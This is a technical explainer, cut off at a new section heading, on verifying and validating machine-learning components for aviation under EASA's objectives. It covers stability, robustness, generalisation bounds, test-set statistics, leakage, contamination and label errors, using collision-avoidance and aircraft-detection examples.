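# Verification and Validation of Machine-Learning Components: Stability, Robustness, Generalisation and Reproducibility

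## What the four requirements ask of a learned component

A machine-learning component, or learned component, is part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from training on data. To build one that recognises aircraft in camera images, engineers collect images and mark the aircraft in them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its outputs agree with the marks, so nobody writes the recognition rules by hand. The function is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and the adjustable numbers are its weights.

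Verifying a learned component means checking that it meets its stated requirements. Validating it means checking that both the requirements and the component suit the intended use. A detector required to find every aircraft within two kilometres could do so and pass verification, but still fail validation because the pilot needs a warning at four kilometres.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which sets out the evidence it expects for learned components. The paper is guidance without legal force. It consists largely of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Four requirements for the model recur in these objectives. Training must be reproducible. The learning algorithm and the trained model must both be stable, so that small changes in their inputs cause only small changes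 in their outputs. The model must be robust, meaning that it performs acceptably in adverse conditions. It must also generalise to inputs that its developers never collected. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a Proposed Issue 03 for comment, widening the scope to include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous applications. The objective numbers and wording used here are those of Issue 2.

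### Two examples

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes its purpose as keeping any intruding aircraft outside a set envelope around the drone. Its logic exists as lookup tables, which engineers train networks to reproduce. Such a network takes a few numbers describing the encounter, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs a recommended manoeuvre. Researchers also use two simplified relatives, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

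MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was a two-year research project carried out for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. Its aim was to find methods applicants could use to meet the harder objectives. The final report of May 2024 covers dataset quality, generalisation, and robustness and stability.

The second example is a camera-based detector that looks for other aircraft in the sky. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) use such a detector throughout *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, their account of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software. They chose it partly because its complexity is typical of the products they expect.

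A collision-avoidance network has far fewer possible inputs than a network that finds aircraft in camera images. Five numerical inputs with 100 values each, for example, give ten billion combinations, which a computer can work through. A colour image 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high holds six million numbers. Even if each could take only two values, the number of possible images would have about 1.8 million digits. The right answers also come from different sources. The lookup table supplies one at every point of its grid for the collision-avoidance network, but a person has to mark the aircraft in a camera image.

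### Operating conditions and datasets

All four requirements refer to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. EASA describes the ODD through its parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them. For a camera, the parameters might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* introduces a tabular language for writing ODDs, because developers have had no further guidance on how to define them. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible image background. It uses the term novelty for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would have fallen outside it if developers had thought of one more parameter. Wildfire smoke could be such a case for a detector whose ODD lists only cloud, fog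 and rain.

A dataset is complete if it contains all relevant conditions, and representative if it contains them in the right proportions. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in use differ from those that produced the test data.

Developers divide their data into three sets. The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the weights: for each example it compares the model's output with the label and changes the weights so as to reduce the difference. On the validation set the developers compare candidate models and choose settings that the algorithm does not learn by itself, such as how large each adjustment should be. They may go round this loop many times. The test set stays out of the loop and serves to evaluate the one model that remains. (The name "validation set" is unfortunate, since its use is part of development and has little to do with validation as defined above.)

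For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the training or validation sets, and its definition of independence also includes a certain level of statistical independence. This matters for camera data, because two video frames a tenth of a second apart are different data points, but a model trained on one has in effect seen the other. A test set can also lose its independence when developers use a poor test result to improve the model. EASA warns that the set may then no longer be valid and that they may need a new one. Cima and colleagues allow several models to be evaluated on one test set, under careful control.

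Training produces the trained model. Engineers then convert it to run on the target hardware, and the result is the inference model, whose weights no longer change. EASA does not currently accept components that keep learning in service.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Aviation software normally follows a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Developers link each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, which helps them find code that serves no requirement and may do something nobody wanted. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed, because untested code may contain an undetected fault. Structural coverage is an example of a coverage criterion, a rule that lists what tests must exercise so that developers can measure how much of it they did.

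Suppose a conventional program makes a drone climb when an intruder at the same height comes closer than 500 metres. An inspector can find the rule, check the number and see whether a test has triggered it. A network's program multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, running the same instructions for every encounter. The 500-metre threshold appears nowhere in it. If the network behaves as though it had such a threshold, many weights jointly produce that behaviour, and changing any one of them can also shift the output for many other encounters.

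Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can establish few direct links from requirements to implementation because they cannot interpret the weights. One test case can also yield 100% structural coverage, since every input exercises all neurons to some degree. Problems start with the requirements, because much of the intended behaviour exists only as examples in the training data. EASA (2026) likewise says, in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, that breaking requirements down step by step may not fully describe what a learned system does.

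EASA still expects applicants to use ordinary assurance when they develop the software that runs the inference model. This can show that the computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. EASA introduced learning assurance to address whether the resulting advice is good, which ordinary assurance does not establish. Learning assurance consists of planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises sufficiently and is sufficiently robust.

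EASA arranges these actions in a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, in which developers set requirements down one arm, from the whole system to its parts, and verify them up the other. The W, which came out of an earlier project by EASA and Daedalean, adds a second V for learning. According to Cima and colleagues, developers first derive requirements for the component and create datasets to match them. They choose the metrics, candidate models and training environment, then train a model and evaluate it on the test set. After converting it, they verify the inference model on its own platform, confirm independently that the data were suitable and correctly used, and return to ordinary verification of the system's requirements. The process is iterative, and a failure at one step can mean going back several steps. mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026),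 a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that the new text also includes both learning assurance and the W. Developers can then use the evidence from all these steps in an assurance argument, a structured case that links the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

### The objectives in exact terms

A is the learning algorithm, D is the training set, and r is the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights. The trained model is f = A(D, r), and f(x) is its output for the input x. E is the average error on a measure suited to the task, such as the share of aircraft that the detector misses. EASA supplies formulas for the stability of the trained model and for generalisation. The other three formulas express EASA's wording in the same notation.

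Reproducibility comes under objective LM-07, which has two parts. The applicant has to take account of the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a family of models, and has to provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. For two trainings with random choices r₁ and r₂ and a stated tolerance τ, this becomes:

|E(A(D, r₁)) − E(A(D, r₂))| ≤ τ

A stricter version uses the same random choices twice and requires identical weights. EASA prescribes neither version and sets no tolerance. Bias, in the objective's first part, is the error that remains because a family of models is too simple for the task. Variance is the error that comes from sensitivity to small fluctuations in the training set. A very flexible family can fit accidents of the data, so EASA recommends only as much complexity as is needed to keep bias low, and gives reproducibility as the reason. However, variance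 concerns changes in the data, so a low-variance family does not guarantee that a second run on the same data will give identical weights.

Changes in the data are the subject of LM-11, which calls for an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA's glossary explains this as ensuring that the model "does not change a lot" when the training data change slightly. If D′ is a slightly altered version of D, then:

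‖A(D, r)(x) − A(D′, r′)(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the ODD

EASA's examples of alterations include replaced data points, added noise and wrong labels. It also mentions the random starting weights, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings as possible sources of instability. The formula compares outputs rather than weights because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, renumbering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights but leaves the function unchanged. Requiring the outputs to be close for every x is strict, and an applicant might propose an average over the ODD instead.

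LM-12 turns to the stability of the trained model. The weights are now fixed and the disturbance affects the input:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here δ limits the size of the disturbance and ε the change in output the applicant will tolerate. EASA means disturbances that one should anticipate in operation, such as sensor noise, and wants the verification to cover the whole ODD. For the collision-avoidance network, δ follows from the sensor's data sheet. If the measured distance can be wrong by ten metres, δ has to allow for an error of that size. Choosing δ is harder for cameras. A vibration that moves the picture sideways by one pixel looks trivial to a person but may change a large share of the pixel values, some of them by a lot, so a disturbance that an engineer would call small can be large in the formula.

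For LM-13, robustness in adverse conditions, let C be one such condition, E(f, C) the model's average error under it, and θ the highest error that is acceptable there:

E(f, C) ≤ θ for each adverse condition C

EASA lists several kinds of test case. Some lie inside the ODD: edge cases, where one condition takes a rare or extreme value; corner cases, where several do so together; and singular points, where a mathematical quantity behaves abnormally, such as a compass bearing jumping from 359 degrees to 0. EASA gives snow and fog as examples for computer vision. Other cases lie outside the distribution of the training data, and adversarial cases are inputs constructed to disrupt the component's expected behaviour. To check stability, a tester only has to compare one output with another. A robustness test also requires the right answer, or at least a decision about what output is acceptable.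 For an input outside the ODD, an alert that it is outside may be enough, since EASA also asks applicants for requirements on detecting such data.

Generalisation takes two objectives. Under LM-04 the applicant provides "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 it verifies them with the test set. The bounds limit the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on the data used to develop it, E_in, and its expected error on new data, E_out:

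G = |E_out − E_in|, with P(G < ε) > 1 − p

The second expression describes a probability over all the training sets of a given size that the developers might have drawn. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.05, it means that the gap would stay below one percentage point for more than 95% of such training sets. It applies only to new data from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover distribution shift. Developers can derive bounds from theory in advance, but EASA accepts that for large networks these are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. As an interim solution, it suggests bounds from the testing phase, which require a large test set.

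EASA's formula takes E_in as the error on the training data, but its glossary also counts validation and test data as "in-sample". A large network can bring its training error close to zero, and its gap then looks much wider when measured from the training error than from the test error. Two applicants could therefore report quite different gaps for the same model.

Under objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10, EASA requires the applicant to repeat the stability and robustness checks on the inference model. Converting the trained model into the inference model can change the precision of the arithmetic, and the applicant has to show that no transformation has damaged the properties established in training.

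### EASA and ISO/IEC terms

Other bodies define these requirements differently. In its draft international standard DIS 24029-3, ISO/IEC (2025) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". It divides robustness into an in-domain part, for special conditions within the intended domain, and an out-of-distribution part, for inputs or proportions that differ from that domain. One of its examples is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, where in-domain robustness covers recording noise from a poor microphone and out-of-distribution robustness covers Austrian speakers. EASA would treat the microphone noise under stability. The draft also defines stability, as invariant output under specified perturbations, but it includes tests for noise in the assessment of robustness.

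| Situation | EASA Issue 2 | ISO/IEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| New input in typical conditions | Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | Performance |
| Ordinary input with sensor noise | Stability of the trained model (LM-12) | In-domain robustness |
| Rare condition within the intended domain | Robustness (LM-13), also covered by LM-12 | In-domain robustness |
| Input from outside the intended domain | Robustness (LM-13) | Out-of-distribution robustness |

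EASA's own use of these terms is not entirely consistent. Its glossary divides robustness into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions, and edge and corner cases appear under both LM-12 and LM-13. The overlap makes sense if LM-12 means disturbing an edge case slightly and checking whether the output changes, and LM-13 means checking whether the output was acceptable in the first place. Galibert and colleagues also point out that EASA's sense of robustness can differ from that of the ISO/IEC standards, so a manufacturer whose report shows "robustness" to camera noise may have good evidence for LM-12 but none for inputs outside the ODD. The following sections use the terms as EASA's objectives do, with stability referring to small, expected disturbances and robustness to adverse conditions.

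### Meeting one requirement and failing another

A collision-avoidance network that always advises "no manoeuvre" can meet all four requirements. No disturbance changes its output, so it satisfies the formula for LM-12 however small ε is. A training procedure that always returns this network is both stable and reproducible. The generalisation gap is close to zero because the network errs about as often on new encounters as on training encounters. If 99 encounters in 100 need no manoeuvre, the network is right 99% of the time but never prevents a collision. To rule it out, an applicant also needs a performance requirement, with an error measure that weights missed collisions appropriately. EASA covers performance in separate objectives (LM-09 and LM-10), and ISO/IEC likewise treat robustness as building on existing performance.

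The opposite failure is a model that stores every training example with its answer. Its training error is zero and anyone can rebuild it exactly, but it has no answer for a new camera image, so its generalisation gap is very large. The lookup tables behind ACAS Xu also store examples with their answers. They are usable because a grid can cover a handful of inputs tolerably well, but no grid could cover six million.

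A learning algorithm can also be reproducible without being stable. If developers fix every random choice, two training runs may give identical results, yet correcting one wrong label in the training set may produce a noticeably different model. Similarly, a detector may generalise well but lack robustness. Its average error on new images can be low even if someone can make it miss an aircraft by deliberately altering an image, because such images hardly ever occur by chance.

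Stability can conflict with usefulness. A collision-avoidance network has to recommend a left turn in some encounters and a right turn in others. If its inputs can vary continuously from one group to the other, there must be a point where an arbitrarily small change in input switches the recommendation. A network that chooses between fixed manoeuvres therefore cannot satisfy the LM-12 formula everywhere unless it always recommends the same one. The applicant has to apply the formula to the numerical scores from which the network picks a manoeuvre, or exclude a margin around each switch and justify its width.

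## Testing on held-out data

The usual evidence that a model generalises is its score on a test set. Suppose the aircraft detector misses the aircraft in 2% of 15,000 test images that played no part in its development. Its developers can use statistics to estimate how often it will miss aircraft in future images, without knowing how the detector works. The estimate depends on where the test images came from, whether their labels are right and how often the developers have already used them.

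### What a test score proves

Let E_test be the average error on n test examples and E_out the expected error on new ones. The error on a single example lies between 0 and 1; for the detector, it is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The test score is misleading if E_out exceeds E_test by at least ε, and Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds the probability of this.

The derivation is short. For any positive number λ, E_out − E_test reaches ε exactly when e^(λn(E_out − E_test)) reaches e^(λnε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given value with a probability of at most its mean divided by that value. Because the examples are independent, the mean of the exponential splits into n factors, one for each example. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) when errors lie between 0 and 1. Hence:

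P(E_out − E_test ≥ ε) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − λnε)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a chosen probability p and solving for ε gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − p:

E_out ≤ E_test + √(ln(1/p) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, p is 0.05, and a margin of one percentage point requires n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 independent examples. The detector's developers can therefore conclude that it will miss at most 3% of aircraft. To also rule out a true error more than one point below the score, they need about 18,400 examples. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed.

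The formula does not include the number of weights or inputs. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs and an image network with six million inputs therefore need the same 15,000 test examples, as long as the developers keep the model fixed during testing. The probability refers to the draw of the test set, rather than the training set as under LM-04, so at most one test set in twenty would give a limit that is too low. Developers who need a limit on the generalisation gap can subtract the known training error from the limit on E_out.

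Hoeffding's inequality allows for errors that vary as much as possible, so it often requires more data than necessary. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) works through a sharper test from the auditing scheme of TÜV Austria, a certification company. In its example, a classifier must be more than 90% accurate and scores 94%. With 100 test examples this is not enough, because a classifier that is only 90% accurate would do at least as well 11.7% of the time. With 200 examples that probability falls to 3.2%, and the classifier passes. Hoeffding's inequality would require 937 examples for the same four-point margin.

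A formula that Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use for held-out data also takes account of the size of the error. If E_out is larger than E_test, then with probability at least 1 − p:

E_test · ln(E_test / E_out) + (1 − E_test) · ln((1 − E_test) / (1 − E_out)) ≤ ln(1/p) / n

For the detector with 2% misses in 15,000 images, this lowers the limit from 3.0% to about 2.3%.

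### When the test finds no failures

Safety requirements often concern failures so rare that a test may not contain any. If a component fails on a fraction q of inputs, the probability of n independent successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still gives this result a 5% chance is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is ln(20), rounded. Putting E_test = 0 into the formula from Lamb and colleagues gives the same limit. About 3,000 failure-free examples therefore support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. For the same examples, Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser limit of 2.2%, because it does not account for how little results vary when failures are rare.

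| Claim at 95% confidence | Test result | Independent examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error at most 1 percentage point above the score | Any | 15,000 |
| Error at most 0.1 points above the score | Any | 1.5 million |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | No failures | 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | One failure | 4,700 |
| Failure rate below 1 in a million | No failures | 3 million |
| Failure rate below 1 in a billion | No failures | 3 billion |

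The last row matters because aviation authorities commonly set the limit for catastrophic failures at one per billion flight hours. Labelling three billion images at ten seconds each would take one person about 950 years without a break. The limit applies to a whole system, which may have other safeguards, so the learned component alone need not always meet it, but testing cannot show that the component does. The same arithmetic applies to failure-free driving or flying, with miles or hours in place of images.

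### Bounds computed from training data

Labelled test images are expensive, and they cannot be used to train the model. The training error requires no separate images, but Hoeffding's inequality does not give the same guarantee for it, because the learning algorithm chose the model for its low error on the training examples.

One way to avoid the problem is to require a bound that holds for every model the algorithm could have returned. If there are M of them, each gets p/M of the permitted probability, and ln(1/p) in the formula becomes ln(M/p). A network with one million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With one million training examples, the margin is 3.3. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is true but useless, and researchers call it vacuous.

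Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a better count in 1971. Their VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples for which a family of models can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. For straight lines that separate points on a plane it is three. EASA gives a bound of this type under LM-04. With n for the number of training examples, it is:

G < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/p)) / n)

If d and n are both one million, the first term in the numerator is one million times ln(2) and the second is negligible. The gap bound is then about 0.83, so a model with no training errors could still be wrong about 83% of the time. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 120 billion examples. A VC dimension of one million is modest for a neural network, because the VC dimension tends to grow at least as fast as the number of weights.

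The values are so large because the bound has to cover the worst model in the family. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks can fit training labels assigned at random. A network trained that way has no training error and does no better than guessing on new images. Any bound that depends only on the family has to allow for this network, even when the applicant's own network learned from correct labels. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise attributes the vacuous results of classical bounds largely to the very large number of parameters in modern models.

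The bound on the gap is tighter for small networks. For a network family with a VC dimension of 10,000, it is about 0.03 with 100 million training examples. This much data is realistic for a collision-avoidance network, because the examples can be taken from the lookup table.

The MLEAP project first compared several types of bounds on miniature models and small datasets, then applied them to a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, one that finds damage in images of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. The MLEAP Consortium reports that bounds for moderately sized networks can be precise, which adds confidence that behaviour seen on the test set will persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. Results also depended on the architecture, so conclusions about one type of network did not carry over easily to another. The consortium warns in particular about measures based on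 the size of the weights, because some of them correlate negatively with generalisation and could lead an applicant to choose the worse of two models.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

More recent bounds can differ between models in the same family. In the PAC-Bayes approach, developers spread a total weight of 1, called the prior, over the possible models before they see any data. After training, the bound includes a penalty that depends on how far the result is from the prior, so a model with a high prior weight has a small penalty.

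A common prior favours models with short descriptions. Every model h gets a binary code of L(h) bits and a prior weight of 2^(−L(h)). If no code is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. Each model can then receive the share p · 2^(−L(h)) of the permitted probability, where the earlier argument gave all of them p/M. Hoeffding's inequality gives:

E_out ≤ E_in + √((L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2n)

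The generalisation bound depends on how far the developers can compress the trained model, not on its number of weights. It holds however they choose the model after seeing the data.

Progress was slow at first. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces it from a first non-vacuous bound by Dziugaite and Roy in 2017 to a 2022 bound of 40.9% on the error of MobileViT, an image classifier, on ImageNet. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time. A bound of 40.9% is therefore a real achievement, but it is still far from what a safety case needs. Many of these bounds also apply only to a compressed version of the network, or to one that draws its weights at random each time it runs, so an applicant would have to fly that version to benefit from the guarantee.

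Lamb and colleagues obtained much tighter results in November 2026 by compressing only a small part of the model. They used five language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They trained a small update on new examples and left the original weights unchanged. Because those weights were fixed beforehand, only the update counts towards the description length. In its most compact form, the update for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 80 bits.

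Their largest dataset, BeaverTails, has 300,567 examples. With that many examples, 80 bits would add about one percentage point to the training error by the formula above. Updates made with LoRA, a standard method, took at least 800,000 bits on the same data, which would add 96 points. Using a somewhat sharper formula, Lamb and colleagues certified error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6% for their compact judges, while every LoRA bound was vacuous. Compactness reduced accuracy on test data by 2.1 to 6.7 points. The bounds are close to the measured error, but a judge that is wrong on a sixth or a fifth of cases may not be good enough.

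Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to compress whole language models. A "student" model generates candidate texts, and a selection rule based on a "teacher" trained on real data picks which of them the student trains on. The student can be rebuilt from its starting point and the list of picks, so the list serves as its code. The code is short because a pick takes bits only where student and teacher differ. The method gives the best generalisation bounds so far for models with a billion parameters, and the bounds tighten as models grow if the training data grow in proportion. But the guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, and it applies to predicting the next piece of text, which is quite different from the error rate on a safety task. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same approach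 as Lamb and colleagues for models that learn from automatically checked answers, and compresses only the change to the pre-trained model.

For an image detector trained from scratch, the formula still requires developers to describe the whole detector in about 284 bits, the size of roughly 35 characters of plain text, to get a one-point margin from a million training images. With 15,000 held-out images, they get the same margin for a detector of any size. Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. On their two smallest datasets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside around 10% of the data. On a dataset of 28,984, it took 1%. Bounds from training data are therefore most useful where labelled examples are very scarce, and EASA's interim solution of relying on the test set is still the practical choice for most components.

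### Independent examples from the conditions of use

Both kinds of bound assume that the examples are independent draws from the conditions in which the component will work. Camera data rarely meet this assumption. Suppose the 15,000 test images come from 50 flights, with 300 images from each. Images from one flight share the weather, the light and often the same intruding aircraft, so the detector's errors on them tend to occur together. If the correlation between errors within a flight is only 0.1, a standard formula from survey statistics gives an effective sample size of 15,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.1), or about 485 independent images. The margin then grows from one percentage point to roughly 5.6 points. Adding images from new flights narrows it much more than adding images from the same flights.

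The conditions also have to match. Schweighofer and colleagues require a written description of how the data arise, what technical conditions the inputs must meet and how to draw a sample, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. Checking a finished dataset against the ODD is a separate task. A well-known experiment shows that much can depend on the sampling procedure.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. The researchers followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same source of photographs and paying online workers to confirm what each one showed. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. For 10,000 independent images, chance explains a difference of about 1.4 points. The drop depended on a detail of the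 selection rule. When the researchers chose only images on which the workers agreed most strongly, average accuracy was slightly higher than on the original set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained most of the drop in accuracy. The 2019 team had matched old and new images by the share of workers who confirmed the label. With few workers per image this share is noisy, and images that reached the required value partly by luck were harder than their measured share suggested. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. For an applicant this is only partly reassuring, because the 2019 team had set out to reproduce a test set and still produced a noticeably harder one, and the statistical margin did not reveal the difference.

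### Using a test set more than once

The formulas also require that the choice of model does not depend on the test set. Developers can still compare several models if they fix the list in advance and use more test examples. A one-point margin requires 15,000 examples for one model, about 26,500 if it must hold for all ten models on a list, and about 49,500 if it must hold for all 1,000.

Test-set scores become unreliable when each model depends on the scores of earlier ones. Suppose a test set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 lists of random answers and sees only their scores. They can reverse every list that gets less than half right, then take a majority vote across all the lists on each question. The combined list scores about 60% on the test set but would get 50% on new questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this kind of attack on machine-learning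 competitions and proposes announcing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which reveals much less about the test set.

Developers who honestly try to improve a model do far less damage than this. The rebuilt ImageNet set provided good evidence, because by 2019 researchers had been tuning classifiers on the original for years. Each point of accuracy gained on the original set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the original's peculiarities, the newest classifiers would have lost most of their advantage on the new images.

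Selective reporting can still distort a comparison. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models have random error in their scores, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. A manufacturer that trains many detectors and reports the best test result creates the same bias, even if it never changes a model in response to a score.

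### Wrong labels

A test measures agreement with the labels. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the measured error can differ from the true error by up to η in either direction. A detector with a measured error of 2% on a test set with 3% wrong labels could be wrong on as many as 5% of the images.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They trained models to flag examples whose given label looked improbable. Online workers then reviewed the flagged examples and confirmed about half as errors. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. These are lower limits because the workers reviewed only flagged examples. Label errors can also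 change which model looks best. On ImageNet with corrected labels, a small network overtook a larger one of the same type once the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by six percentage points.

Newer test sets have similar problems. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts re-examine 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge for language models. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% had errors.

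For very low failure rates, label quality can matter more than sample size. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, developers need 3,000 examples and a labelling error rate well below 1 in 1,000. Reviewing every apparent failure by hand removes only the labelling mistakes that count against the model. If a person overlooked a distant aircraft while labelling and the detector misses it too, the test records a success and nobody reviews the image. This is likely to happen when the same people labelled the training images, because the detector may have learned to repeat their mistakes. The collision-avoidance network avoids this problem, although its table may not always contain the best advice.

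### Leakage and contamination

Leakage occurs when a model receives information during development that it will not have in use. Its test score then partly reflects what it has memorised. The simplest case is an example that appears in both the training and test sets, but Schweighofer and colleagues list subtler ones. An early system for detecting pneumonia used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in the training and validation sets, and the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. Performance fell when the developers later kept each patient's images in a single set. Splitting neighbouring video frames between sets creates the same risk for an aircraft detector.

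Leakage can also come from data preparation. If developers scale all images by the average brightness of the whole dataset, the training data contain some information about the test images. In another example from Schweighofer and colleagues, recordings of different bird species come from sources that use different audio formats, so a classifier can score well by recognising the format. Even a properly separated test set does not reveal this problem, because it has the same flaw as the training set.

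Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected published reviews that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. They also re-examined studies that predict civil wars, where complex models had seemed to outperform older statistical methods by a wide margin. Once they corrected the leakage, the advantage largely disappeared. By 2024, their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list includes only known cases, so it does not show what share of all papers is affected. Outside academic work, Schweighofer and colleagues name leakage among the common pitfalls in their own audits of industrial systems.

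A language model's training data may include much of the public internet, and with it the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced none from a set published after its release. Contamination also explains why other researchers had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when training rewarded random answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues saw steady improvement only with correct rewards.

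A contaminated test can no longer measure a model's ability, though the model may still have it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, while the most capable ones showed little or no drop. New test data are the surest remedy, and a manufacturer that flies its own cameras can produce them. Such a manufacturer risks contamination when it starts from a network that someone else has trained on public images and then tests it on public images too. The bounds of Lamb and colleagues likewise hold only if the original model was never trained on the certification data.

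### Averages and rare subgroups

Even a perfectly conducted test gives only an average over all inputs. If a fraction w_g of inputs belongs to subgroup g, with error E_g, the overall error is the sum of w_g · E_g over all subgroups, so a large E_g can have little effect on the overall error when w_g is small. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that checks metal parts for scratches. If 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red, the system can reach 80% accuracy by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. In a sample with equal numbers of both colours, the same score would require at least 60% accuracy on the red parts.

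Even a large random sample can contain too few examples of a rare subgroup to measure its failure rate well. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows an aircraft close to a low sun. A random sample of 15,000 images will contain about 15 of them. If the detector finds the aircraft in all 15, the failure rate in this subgroup could still be as high as 18%. To show that it is below 1%, developers need about 300 such images without a failure, which would mean collecting some 300,000 at random. Developers can instead collect low-sun images deliberately, which takes less work, then report the result separately and weight these images by their true frequency when computing the overall error.

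Testing more subgroups raises the chance that a component passes at least one test by luck. If a component falls just short of 20 requirements and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64% when the tests are independent. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted 5% among the tests. With 20 subgroups, this raises the number of failure-free images needed in each from about 300 to about 600.

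Whether errors cluster within an encounter also matters. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 encounters of 50 images each and misses the aircraft in 2% of the images. It may miss one image in every encounter, which hardly matters because the next image follows a moment later. Or it may miss all 50 images in two encounters and give the pilot no warning. The test score is 98% in both cases. The MLEAP Consortium raises the same point when it asks what 95% accuracy means if the distribution of the 5% of errors is unknown. A score per encounter would be more informative, but the developers would then have 100 independent examples instead of the 5,000 they seemed to have.

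## Checking that a dataset covers the operating conditions

The guarantees behind a test score hold only if the test examples come from the conditions in which the component will be used. Developers therefore compare the dataset with the operational design domain (ODD) to check that the data are complete and representative. When the component takes only a few numerical inputs, much of this work is counting examples, but for images developers must first decide what to count.

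### From the ODD to a list of parameters

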